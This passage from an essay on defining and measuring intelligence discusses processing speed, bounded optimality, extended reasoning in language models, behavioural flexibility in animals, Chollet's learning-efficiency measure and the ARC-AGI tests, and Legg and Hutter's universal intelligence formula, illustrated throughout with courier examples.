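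Even if the causal theory were true, a small increase in speed would produce only a small increase in scores. If nicotine made people faster by a fifth of a standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.5 between speed and scores were entirely due to speed raising scores, then scores would rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 IQ points. An experiment with 47 people could easily miss that. The experiment is evidence against a large, immediate effect of speed, but it doesn't rule out a small one, or one that builds up over years of faster learning.

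Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) found a different problem for the theory in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*. They analysed 1,176 people's results on 24 pattern puzzles that became steadily harder and had no time limit. People with higher intelligence scores solved the first eight puzzles faster but took longer to solve the other 16. Those with higher scores were also faster on simple tests of processing speed.

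The test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so better solvers saw more of the hard puzzles, which alone would raise their average time. Schirner and colleagues avoided this by comparing people on each puzzle separately and counting only correct answers. Guessing may still bias the result, because some weaker solvers presumably guessed, and a lucky guess counts as a very fast correct answer. People who cared more about the test may also have worked longer and scored higher. The finding still shows that good solvers don't answer everything quickly, but it doesn't show that their brains complete fewer steps per second.

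### When to stop thinking

Taking longer often makes an answer more accurate. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. A person can answer sooner by thinking faster or by stopping earlier, but normally only stopping earlier makes the answer less accurate.

Schirner and colleagues offer an explanation of how brains might make this trade-off. They built computer models of 650 participants' brains, each with 379 regions, and connected each model to a small circuit that chose between two options. When activity in the regions feeding the circuit was less synchronised, the circuit chose quickly and made more mistakes. More synchronised activity let it gather evidence for longer. The models show that this mechanism is possible, but the direct evidence from the participants' brains is weak. The time participants took to solve puzzles correlated at only 0.13 with how closely activity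 in different brain regions rose and fell together.

A faster thinker may do best by taking more time. Suppose a courier has to choose between two roads, one of which is closed, and can ask passers-by. Each passer-by independently gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and the courier follows the majority. The chance of choosing correctly is 70 per cent after one answer, 78.4 after three, 83.7 after five, 87.4 after seven and 90.1 after nine. Suppose also that each minute of delay lowers the chance of success by three percentage points.

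A slow courier who needs a minute for each question does best by asking three people, for a net score of

78.4 − 3 × 3 = 69.4.

Asking five people would bring the score down to 68.7. A courier who needs half a minute for each question does best by asking seven people, for a net score of

87.4 − 3.5 × 3 = 76.9.

The fast courier learns more from each minute of asking and therefore asks for three and a half minutes, while the slow one asks for three. If something similar happens with hard puzzles, good solvers could have faster minds and still take longer to answer.

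### The best program for a given machine

It would be unfair to criticise the slow courier for asking only three people, since asking more would make things worse. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, defined a standard for machines that takes such limits into account. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment:

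best program = the program *p*, among those that machine *M* can run, with the highest expected value of running *p* on *M*.

The time a program takes affects how much it contributes to a goal, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. One example is a machine that sorts letters by reading the postcodes. A program that always reads them correctly is useless if the next letter arrives before it has finished. A cruder program that usually reads the postcode correctly in time may be the best one for that machine.

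Bounded optimality separates how well a program uses a machine from how fast the machine is. If couriers can only decide in advance how many people to ask, the slow courier who asks three is bounded optimal. A fast courier who also asks three is not bounded optimal, but still beats the slow one with a score of 73.9. A fast courier who asks only one person scores 68.5, less than the slow courier, despite being twice as fast.

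Finding the best program for a machine is usually too difficult, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. Roughly, a program meets it if there is some fixed number *k* such that, on all sufficiently hard tasks, running the program on a machine *k* times as fast would make it at least as good as the best program on the original machine. This standard ignores any fixed difference in speed, but not every difference in method. In the search calculation, considering 15 options instead of 30 at each step cuts the work by a factor of 2 for one step, 64 for six steps and more than a million for 20. Because this factor keeps growing with the number of steps, no fixed increase in speed can make up for it on every task.

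Bounded optimality alone does not measure intelligence. A thermostat may well run the best possible program for a device with one switch, but it can do very little. A slow machine and a fast one can both be bounded optimal even though the fast one reaches many more goals. The idea is more useful for finding out why a system failed. If the system already ran the best program for its machine, it needed better hardware or more time. Otherwise, a better program would have helped.

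### Giving AI models longer to reason

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Letting a model write twice as many steps is much like doubling its speed under a fixed deadline, so experiments on longer reasoning can measure the benefit of extra processing.

Some of the largest gains have come with changes in method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model by rewarding it for correct answers. During training, the model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and its chains of reasoning became much longer. The model also learned to check its work and try other approaches, so the improvement did not come from longer reasoning alone.

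Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, came closer to changing only the length of the reasoning. Whenever their model was about to stop, they added the word "Wait", which often led it to continue and sometimes to correct itself. This raised its score on the same competition from 50 to 57 per cent. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about two more correct answers.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Some were very easy counting questions with irrelevant details. For example, a question might mention an apple and an orange, give a probability that the apple is a particular variety, and then ask how many fruits there are. Anthropic's Claude models became more likely to use the irrelevant number as they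 reasoned for longer. When predicting students' grades in another task, models that reasoned for longer sometimes gave less weight to hours of study, which was a good predictor, and more to features that only sounded relevant.

The results from Gema and colleagues show that extra reasoning steps help only if the method uses them well. A system that keeps reasoning after finding the right answer may abandon that answer. The results don't show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use, because Gema and colleagues chose these tasks to expose failures.

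Michael Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink It*, had models answer each question several times and found that the shortest chains of reasoning were up to 34.5 per cent more accurate than the longest. This doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a model that has made a mistake may write more to correct it.

Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, avoided this problem by prompting models to keep thinking. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. With the same total amount of reasoning, the models did up to 20 per cent better when they produced several independent answers and gave the most common one. The example of the couriers and passers-by suggests why this could work. Seven people who make independent mistakes are more reliable than one, but asking the same person seven times may only produce the same mistake.

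The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may waste fewer steps. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter can't show whether they do, because even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra's score was so close to perfect that extra reasoning could barely improve it.

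## Does flexibility make a system more intelligent?

A system that keeps repeating a method that has stopped working gains little from more processing steps. It needs the flexibility to try another method. In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, the psychologist William James (1918) treated something close to this ability as the sign that a mind is at work.

### A fixed end and varying means

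James compares iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card and stay there, although a path round its edge would bring them to the magnet. If somebody builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs it or finds a way round. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog that needs air swims back down and searches until it finds the rim. The filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block it, whereas Romeo keeps the same end and varies his path to reach it. James's criterion of mentality is the pursuit of future ends together with a choice of means.

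Going round an obstacle often means moving away from the goal. Suppose a courier stands on a river bank directly opposite an address 100 metres away, and the nearest bridge is 400 metres upstream. At the bridge, the courier will be about 412 metres from the address (√(400² + 100²)). A courier who took only steps that brought the address closer would never set off. Mathematicians call such a position a local minimum, because every small move increases the distance to the goal even though a better position exists further away.

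In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) builds flexibility into his definition of intelligence as the degree of competence in moving through a space towards desirable regions without getting trapped in local minima. The space can be physical, or it can be a range of possible body shapes or chemical states.

McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, use James's idea in this broader sense. Their main example is a tadpole whose eyes, mouth and other facial organs start out in the wrong places. It still becomes a normal frog, because the organs move along unusual paths until they reach roughly the right arrangement. McMillen and Levin don't claim that the cells have experiences or anything like human thought. They also suggest that some systems find more detours than others because they can survey a larger area and a longer stretch of time. A courier with a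 map can see the bridge on it, while the frog under the jar has to swim around until it finds the rim.

James wanted a test for whether a mind is present, whereas McMillen and Levin treat the ability as a matter of degree. One of James's examples shows why degrees work better. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If an experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Pflüger and Lewes, who wrote before James, concluded that the frog was acting for a purpose, because if the acid had merely triggered a movement, the frog would only have kept moving the stump. James reports their argument without endorsing it, and a few pages later he compares the regularity of such movements to that of a jumping-jack, a toy whose legs jerk when somebody pulls a string.

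The frog's behaviour could come from a simple mechanism that moves the right foot first and then, if the irritation continues, the left. Switching methods once is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. The evidence is stronger when a system gets past many different obstacles, especially ones that neither evolution nor a designer could have prepared it for. The rulebook courier raises the same problem, since a long enough rulebook can cover every obstacle its writer foresaw.

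### New means, new goals and new skills

*Intelligent Behaviour* (Coelho Mollo, 2022) treats flexibility as one of four features of intelligent systems. Such a system behaves, often enough, in ways that suit a variety of circumstances, serve goals it plausibly has, and change appropriately both with past experience and when circumstances are new or uncertain. Changing behaviour is not enough if the changes are inappropriate, as when a courier changes course at every rumour of a traffic jam.

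Flexibility can take three forms:

- Changing the means, such as taking another street when a bridge closes.
- Changing the goal, such as heading for a new address when the sender redirects the parcel.
- Learning a new skill, as when floods close every bridge and a courier learns to row.

A goal-based definition does not require any of these forms of flexibility. The route courier can make a delivery whenever the usual bridge is open, and so has some ability to enable actions that contribute to the sender's goal. But each form of flexibility can make a system more intelligent.

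The ability to change the means comes closest to being a requirement for intelligence. Newell and Simon wrote of achieving ends "in the face of variations", and no fixed sequence of actions can do that if the variations are large. Barandiaran and Rama go further in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, where they count behaviour as genuinely goal-directed only if the system compensates for disturbances or tries alternative strategies. The system must also stop or continue in a way that makes sense, by recognising success, persisting for the sake of the goal or giving up coherently. If they are right, a courier who only follows a fixed list of turns isn't really pursuing the delivery, though the turns still serve the sender's goal.

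The ability to change goals matters less. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, hold that in a changing environment a system has to go beyond narrow goals set in advance and change its own goals. This helps an organism survive, but a chess program whose only goal is to win can still be excellent at choosing moves. Taking up a new goal makes a system more intelligent only relative to a standard that includes the new goal. For example, a courier who easily gives up a delivery to go fishing has changed goals without getting any better at delivering parcels.

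Authors disagree most about learning. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, count it among four properties that together constitute intelligence, along with motivation, prediction and an understanding of causes. Their idea of learning includes making new tools and skills. Albus allowed that a creature could be intelligent by instinct alone. Under a goal-based definition, learning isn't required either, because a system that already knows how to row doesn't need to learn it. But nobody can prepare a system for everything in advance, so a system that learns will usually be able to do more in an unpredictable environment.

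A flexible system may also fail less badly. The Cogsweb Project's *Flexibility* describes "graceful degradation", which many computer programs lack. When a program receives unexpected input, it often prints an error message and stops. A more flexible system would reinterpret the input, change its strategy or ask for help. It might then succeed more slowly or less accurately, which is usually better than not succeeding at all.

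Coelho Mollo prefers a threshold of generality and flexibility, below which a system doesn't count as intelligent. Without one, he argues, bacteria and plants might count as slightly intelligent, and calling them that would add little to calling them cognitive. He also excludes Deep Blue, since it chooses well in only one kind of task. A definition under which a calculator is slightly intelligent has no such threshold. He acknowledges that the disagreement is partly about words, since a scale with enough distinctions added would amount to his own view. On either approach, the map courier ranks above the route courier.

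### The wasp and the cricket

A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* has become the standard example of an inflexible animal. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside alone. Then she comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, she did this forty times in a row. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical, and Dennett used the story for three decades.

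Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced Wooldridge's account to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the test in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times without any change in her behaviour, but wasps in another colony of the same species soon began to drag the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested a wasp of another species on several days. Each time, she gave up the separate visit after they had moved her grasshopper four to seven times. A 1931 book that was probably Wooldridge's source mentioned the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

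In the most systematic test that Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann (1985) moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different places, two to eight centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times and ten broke out of the loop. Five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. When she tested 14 wasps again, four stayed in the loop and five broke out. So some wasps do keep repeating the visit, but many others of the same species don't.

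The visit may also be useful. Brockmann thought it helps because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it into the burrow backwards. Walter Teschner noticed in 1959 that some wasps turn round inside the burrow, so a wasp that stopped going in would have to learn a new way to turn.

Even a rare danger can justify a routine inspection. Suppose that a visit takes 30 seconds, and that in one burrow out of 100 something inside would trap the cricket and delay the wasp by an hour. A wasp that never looked would save 30 seconds per cricket but lose an average of 3,600 ÷ 100 = 36 seconds, so always looking is slightly better. This justifies the first visit but not the fifteenth, because the burrow is unlikely to have changed within a minute. If wasps don't need the visit to turn round, the ones that broke out of the loop acted more intelligently.

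A wasp can fail this test and still be flexible in other ways. Keijzer also describes Gerard Baerends's work on a digger wasp that looks after several nests. She inspects a nest, then brings it more or fewer caterpillars depending on how far the larva has grown and how much food is left. The inspection can still affect what she brings the next day. But her routine for pulling in a caterpillar is fairly rigid, and Baerends could make a wasp repeat it up to twenty times.

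### Crows that build their own tools

A stronger test of flexibility gives an animal a problem that its usual means can't solve. Auguste von Bayern and colleagues did this in *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018), with eight crows of a species that habitually uses sticks to reach food. They put food in a box, out of reach of the birds' beaks, and provided pieces that were each too short to reach it. The crows could make a longer tool by fitting some pieces into others, but none had done this before.

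Four of the eight crows combined pieces without any training and used them to get the food. One of the four also made tools from three and four pieces when two were not long enough. Whether the crows combined pieces depended on where the food was, whereas a bird that simply enjoyed fitting pieces together would have done so wherever the food was. The crows seem to have changed their means because of the distance to the goal.

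The experiment shows what some crows can do, but only eight took part and half of them failed, so it doesn't show what is typical of the species. It also doesn't rule out that a crow joined its first two pieces by accident. A bird that repeats an accident only when it needs a longer tool has still learned something useful, but that is less impressive than working out the solution in advance. These crows already use tools, so making a longer stick is a smaller step for them than it would be for a pigeon.

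### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system uses that knowledge and data to learn new skills.

Suppose two apprentices are learning to use the weather and the state of the river to predict which bridges will be closed. Both reach 90 per cent accuracy, but one needs 10 examples and the other 1,000. A test at the end gives them the same score. Then engineers rebuild the bridges, and the old patterns no longer hold. If the apprentices see 10 new examples a day, one is back at 90 per cent after a day and the other after 100 days. If the engineers make changes every two months, the slower apprentice never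 gets back to 90 per cent.

The number of examples can mislead too, because the quicker apprentice may have spent years in a town with similar bridges. Chollet therefore counts prior knowledge as well as experience. For a given task and level of skill, a simplified form of his measure is

learning efficiency = difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalising is harder when the examples contain less information about what the task requires. The full measure averages over many tasks and gives more weight to more valuable skills.

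If neither apprentice knew anything useful beforehand, the quicker one is 100 times as efficient (1,000 ÷ 10). But if the years in the other town were worth 990 examples, both have used the equivalent of 1,000 and are equally efficient.

The formula is hard to use with real numbers because Chollet defines its terms by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can calculate. It is also unclear how much prior knowledge to attribute to humans, whose brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests, which should use unfamiliar tasks, give few examples and require only knowledge that every test-taker has.

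Chollet's measure also assesses something slightly different from a goal-based definition. Once both apprentices have learned the signs, they are equally good at choosing an open bridge today, but the quicker one would become useful again sooner after a change. A goal-based definition can count that advantage if it covers goals over a long enough period, but it gives no reason to ignore what the slower apprentice can do now.

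### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The test-taker sees a new grid and must produce the correct result, square by square. The rules differ from task to task, but they only require basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

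ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules, and some tasks combine several rules. In May 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0 per cent. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 95.0 per cent for its model GPT-6 Astra.

One reading is that models have become more flexible. The test uses tasks whose answers ARC Prize doesn't publish, so a model can't pass by remembering a rule it has already seen. It has to find a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case, much as a person does.

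The other reading is that models have had more training on similar tasks. A company can generate millions of coloured grids with hidden rules and train a model on them. The model may then have practised most of the operations that the test combines, even if it has never seen the exact tasks. When o3 did well on the earlier test, ARC-AGI-1, in December 2024, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on 75 per cent of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, but it makes the score weaker evidence of learning from a few examples.

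Both readings may be partly right, because practice on many different puzzles can teach a general way of solving them. The score alone can't show how far each is right. It measures skill after a few examples, while Chollet's formula also includes the model's prior knowledge. Companies seldom publish enough about their training to estimate that knowledge. A better test would use a kind of task that has no existing training material. ARC-AGI-3 moved in this direction by replacing grids with games, though Astra's score there depends heavily on the harness, and developers could have trained earlier models on similar games.

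Which reading is correct also matters more for some definitions than for others. Chollet's measure rises only if models need less knowledge and experience for the same skill. Under a goal-based definition, a model that can find hidden rules is more intelligent than one that can't, however much training it needed. But anyone who wants to predict how well the model will handle a completely different problem needs to know which reading is correct.

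### Updating and switching

If flexibility were central to human intelligence, people who switch easily between tasks might be expected to do better on intelligence tests. Friedman, Miyake and colleagues (2006), in *Not all executive functions are related to intelligence*, examined this in a sample of young adult twins. Executive functions are the mental abilities that control other mental processes. The study compared three of them with intelligence:

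- Updating means replacing old information in working memory with new information. In a typical task, people see a series of letters and have to keep track of the last few.
- Shifting means switching between tasks. In a typical task, a cue shows whether to classify the next item by its colour or its shape.
- Inhibition means holding back an automatic response.

Updating was closely related to intelligence scores. Once Friedman and colleagues accounted for the overlap between the three abilities, shifting and inhibition had only small, statistically nonsignificant relationships with intelligence. In children aged 7 to 13, intelligence is related to all three, but mainly to updating.

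This doesn't show that flexibility has little to do with intelligence, because the cue in a switching task tells people when to change and what to change to. The task therefore measures how well they carry out a switch, not whether they would notice without a cue that a method has failed and think of another, as Romeo did when he climbed the wall.

The usual score for switching, the extra time a person takes when the task changes, is also hard to interpret. Suppose one person takes 600 milliseconds when the task stays the same and 800 when it changes, while another takes 900 and 1,000. The second person takes less extra time (100 milliseconds compared with 200) but is slower in both conditions. Friedman and colleagues reduced the influence of any single task by combining several for each ability, but they still told people what to do next in every switching task.

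Updating may help people find new means to a goal. To work out a detour, a courier who finds a bridge closed has to drop the assumption that it is open, keep the other facts in mind and add new ones while comparing routes. Puzzles in intelligence tests similarly require a person to try a rule, reject it and remember what was wrong with it. This would explain why updating correlates with intelligence test scores, although the correlation doesn't prove that updating causes higher scores.

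### When a routine is better

Flexibility has drawbacks. Planning takes time, which is why the route courier did slightly better than the map courier in a town where the bridge hardly ever closed. A flexible system can also mistakenly respond to changes that haven't happened.

Suppose a courier's usual route gives a 95 per cent chance of arriving by noon if the bridge is open and no chance if it is closed. A detour gives a 60 per cent chance either way. Drivers report every closure, but they also wrongly report one on 10 per cent of the mornings when the bridge is open. The courier can ignore these reports or take the detour whenever there is one.

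| Bridge closed on | Punctual if the courier ignores reports | Punctual if the courier always heeds reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 morning in 100 | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| 1 morning in 10 | 85.5% | 88.4% |

Where closures are rare, most reports are false. If the bridge closes on one morning in 100, a report means only a 9 per cent chance that it is closed, compared with 53 per cent if it closes on one morning in ten. The detour is better when the chance of closure exceeds about 37 per cent, since 0.95 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.60. A courier who knows this will ignore the reports in the first town and heed them in the second, getting the better result in both. The ability to change course does no harm if the courier also judges well when to use it.

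*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) argues that natural selection favours automatic behaviour for particular tasks in stable conditions, because it is reliable and efficient. General intelligence would help mainly in unstable conditions, and it requires large amounts of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it fits what biologists know about the human brain, which makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about a fifth of its energy at rest.

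The argument would explain why most species haven't evolved larger brains, since an animal needs only enough intelligence for its surroundings. An animal with a more flexible brain could be more intelligent than others of its species and still leave fewer offspring, if it had to find extra food every day to maintain an ability it rarely used.

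## Does success in more situations make a system more intelligent?

An animal that never leaves its usual surroundings gains little from being able to cope elsewhere, but that ability may still make it more intelligent. It does under Legg and Hutter's definition, in which robustness across a wide range of environments is central to intelligence.

Two couriers are easy to compare if one succeeds in every town where the other does, and in several more. The comparison is harder if one is excellent in a single town and the other is fair in three, because we then need a way to combine results from different towns. Legg and Hutter's formula is the best-known proposal for doing this.

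### From one environment to all of them

In Legg and Hutter's formal model, an agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, which they call V. Comparing totals can be awkward because the result may depend on how many rounds are counted. In one of their examples, an agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 per round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to about 900.

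Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. The relative value of early and late rewards then depends on the environment. If later rewards were instead reduced at a fixed rate, the choice of rate would determine whether a system scores higher by waiting for a larger reward.

Legg and Hutter include every such environment that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same positive weight if the total is to be finite. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.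 If simple environments count for more, systems that prefer simple explanations will do better on average.

To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A series of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, while a typical random series of that length has no short description. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the formula is

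intelligence = the sum, over all these environments, of 2⁻ᴷ × V.

Nobody can calculate this number exactly, for the same reason as with Chollet's formula, but Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition that practical tests can approximate.

The formula also accounts for luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a player who can win a $10 note in each of 20 rounds by answering "yes", but who doesn't know that anyone who says "yes" in the 13th round will be shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern by then might say "no" and survive. An environment with such a trap needs a longer description than one in which "yes" always wins $10, so the formula gives it less weight, and players who notice the pattern do better overall.

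### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three towns. A specialist courier succeeds perfectly in Ashford and fails in the other two, while a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| | Ashford | Birchley | Coldwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's V | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalist's V | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the shortest descriptions of the towns take 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The generalist wins:

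specialist: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

generalist: (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) × 0.6 = 0.525.

If Birchley takes 3 bits instead of 2, its weight falls to 0.125. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist's score falls to 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, which is lower than the specialist's.

The length of a description depends on the programming language. If Birchley's streets form a grid, a language with a built-in command for grids can describe the town briefly, while a language without one needs more bits. Somebody has to choose the language (technically, the reference machine that runs the programs), and that choice can change which courier counts as more intelligent, even if the couriers and the towns stay the same.

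Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, a chess specialist, with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. The learner takes the most promising action 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. It would play chess terribly, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. This ranking is useful to someone who has to send one of the two into an unknown environment, but not to someone who wants advice on a chess move. A goal-based definition can compare the systems in either case, as long as one states the environments.

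### How much can the language matter?

The choice of language can change K only by a limited amount. A program written in one language will run in another with a translator added, so K can rise by no more than the translator's length. But even a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million (2²⁰). Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent.

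Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for any system a computer could run, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any system can. Even a system that does nothing can score this well if the machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the system does nothing and permanently stops all reward as soon as it acts.

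The same method can give an excellent system a very low score. AIXI is a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. It gets the highest possible score when it and the formula use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter put nearly all the weight on an environment that never rewards agents whose first move matches AIXI's and always rewards all others. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

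A bad choice of language does less harm to a system that only makes predictions, because each wrong prediction helps to correct it and the number of extra mistakes is limited. A system that acts may never find out that it is wrong. For example, a courier who firmly believes that the north bridge is deadly will never cross it and learn that it is safe.

The usual reply is that these machines are contrived and that natural ones behave sensibly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested this with BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They used randomly generated programs, which were more likely to be short than long, as environments. Their agents ranged from one that acted at random to one that approximated AIXI, with several standard learning algorithms in between. Over 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness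 expected. In shorter runs, the approximation to AIXI no longer scored highest, apparently because it learned slowly. Small changes to the language, such as changing the number of values a memory cell could hold, made no important difference.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. All the variants were closely related to one language, and Legg and Veness call for tests with others. They could recognise the right order only because they already knew roughly how good the agents were. A measure of intelligence is most useful when people disagree about which of two systems is better, and in those cases the choice of language could still affect the ranking.

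Nobody has found a reference machine that is clearly the natural choice. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to favour machines that other machines can easily simulate. It failed because the calculation had no stable solution. One could also require short translators to and from some standard language, but someone would have to choose that language.

### Why not count every situation equally?

If every possible situation had the same weight, no system would be more intelligent than any other, even though equal weights may seem a fairer way to avoid the problem.

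Suppose a recipient is either at home or at work on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible patterns. The courier goes to one place each morning and then learns where the recipient was. If all eight patterns count equally, every rule for choosing where to go, however clever, succeeds on exactly 1.5 mornings on average. Always going to the house does as well as going wherever the recipient was the day before. Whatever has happened so far, the recipient is at home next in half the remaining patterns and at work in the other half, so earlier mornings don't help the courier predict the next one.

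The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this result. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods do equally well on average when every possible problem of a certain kind counts equally. One method can be better than another only if some problems count for more.

For example, suppose that people usually stay in one place, so the two patterns without any change get half the total weight and the other six share the rest. A courier who starts at the house and then goes wherever the recipient was the day before now succeeds on about 1.8 mornings on average, while one who always goes to the house still succeeds on 1.5. Learning from experience now helps because more weight goes to patterns in which the recipient's past location predicts the next one.

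Another way to avoid weights is to call one system better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that, over all computable environments, this test never ranks one system above another. This is because wherever two systems choose differently, some environment rewards one choice forever and punishes the other.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) replaces the weighted sum with an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there. One environment can't decide the question alone because, in an environment without chance, any agent's score can be matched by an agent that, like the route courier, ignores everything it observes and repeats the same list of actions. But a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that, with finitely many voters, any voting rule that meets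 a few modest conditions lets a single voter decide every outcome. With infinitely many voters, other rules exist, but nobody can write one out in full. Different rules can also give different winners, so the result depends on the choice of voting rule, as it previously depended on the choice of weights.

### Do simple environments count for too much?

In Legg and Hutter's formula, an environment that takes 100 more bits to describe gets about 10³⁰ times less weight. Guessing coin tosses takes far fewer bits to describe than chess, and chess takes far fewer than running a hospital. A system could therefore get a high score by being very good at tiny puzzles, even if it were useless at everything people care about.

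Complex environments still get some of the weight because there are far more of them than simple ones. In Legg and Veness's sample, programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40 per cent, and a significant share had 20 symbols or more. But a long random program usually doesn't resemble a real setting such as a hospital. Legg and Veness could not make sense of many of the environments with about 30 symbols, and it is unclear why success in them should matter.

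It is better to choose the weights to suit the question. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine could resemble the real world, so that each problem's weight would match the chance of meeting it. The measure would then no longer be universal, because it would depend on facts about our world. For most purposes this is an advantage. A delivery company wants to know how couriers do on the mornings it faces, with more weight on common conditions and on parcels that mustn't be late. A system's robustness depends on which situations count and how much, just as an action's contribution depends on the alternative.

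### What a widely successful system must have learned

Broad success can also be evidence that a system contains a model of what it controls. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem, often quoted as proof that good control requires such a model, proves much less, because the "model" could be a rule that gives the same response in every state. More recent theorems come closer to proving that good control requires a model.

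Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if a system always does nearly as well as possible across many changes in its surroundings, it must have learned an approximate causal model, which specifies what affects what and how strongly. Their proof reconstructs the model from the points at which the system changes its decision.

For example, suppose that an old bridge gets a courier to the address on time unless it floods, which happens only when the river is high. A slower new bridge gives a 70 per cent chance whatever the river does. An experimenter can raise the river by opening a sluice, and tells the courier how likely this is. If the courier always makes the best choice and changes to the new bridge when the chance of a high river passes 50 per cent, the two bridges must be equally good at that point. If *p* is the chance that a high river floods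 the old bridge, then

1 − 0.5 × *p* = 0.7, so *p* = 0.6.

The courier may never have mentioned floods, but their choices show that they have learned how often a high river causes one.

The theorem requires success under changes to every relevant part of the environment, and it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. It also assumes that the system knows what has changed. This assumption makes the conclusion stronger, because coping with unknown changes is harder and requires at least as much knowledge.

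Finally, success in more situations is a sign of greater intelligence only if the system has to make different decisions to achieve it. The courier whose vehicle can handle any road surface doesn't meet this condition, because the same turns are always best. The vehicle makes the differences between surfaces unimportant, so the courier doesn't need to know about them.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for systems that pursue many goals in an unchanging environment. Their method is to offer the system a choice between two goals and see which it attempts. For example, a courier who has to make 100 ferry crossings might succeed either by turning left at the start and then having at most *k* late crossings, or by turning right at the start and then having more than *k*. A good courier picks whichever is more likely. If the courier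 starts turning left once *k* reaches about 30, the ferry must be late about 30 per cent of the time.

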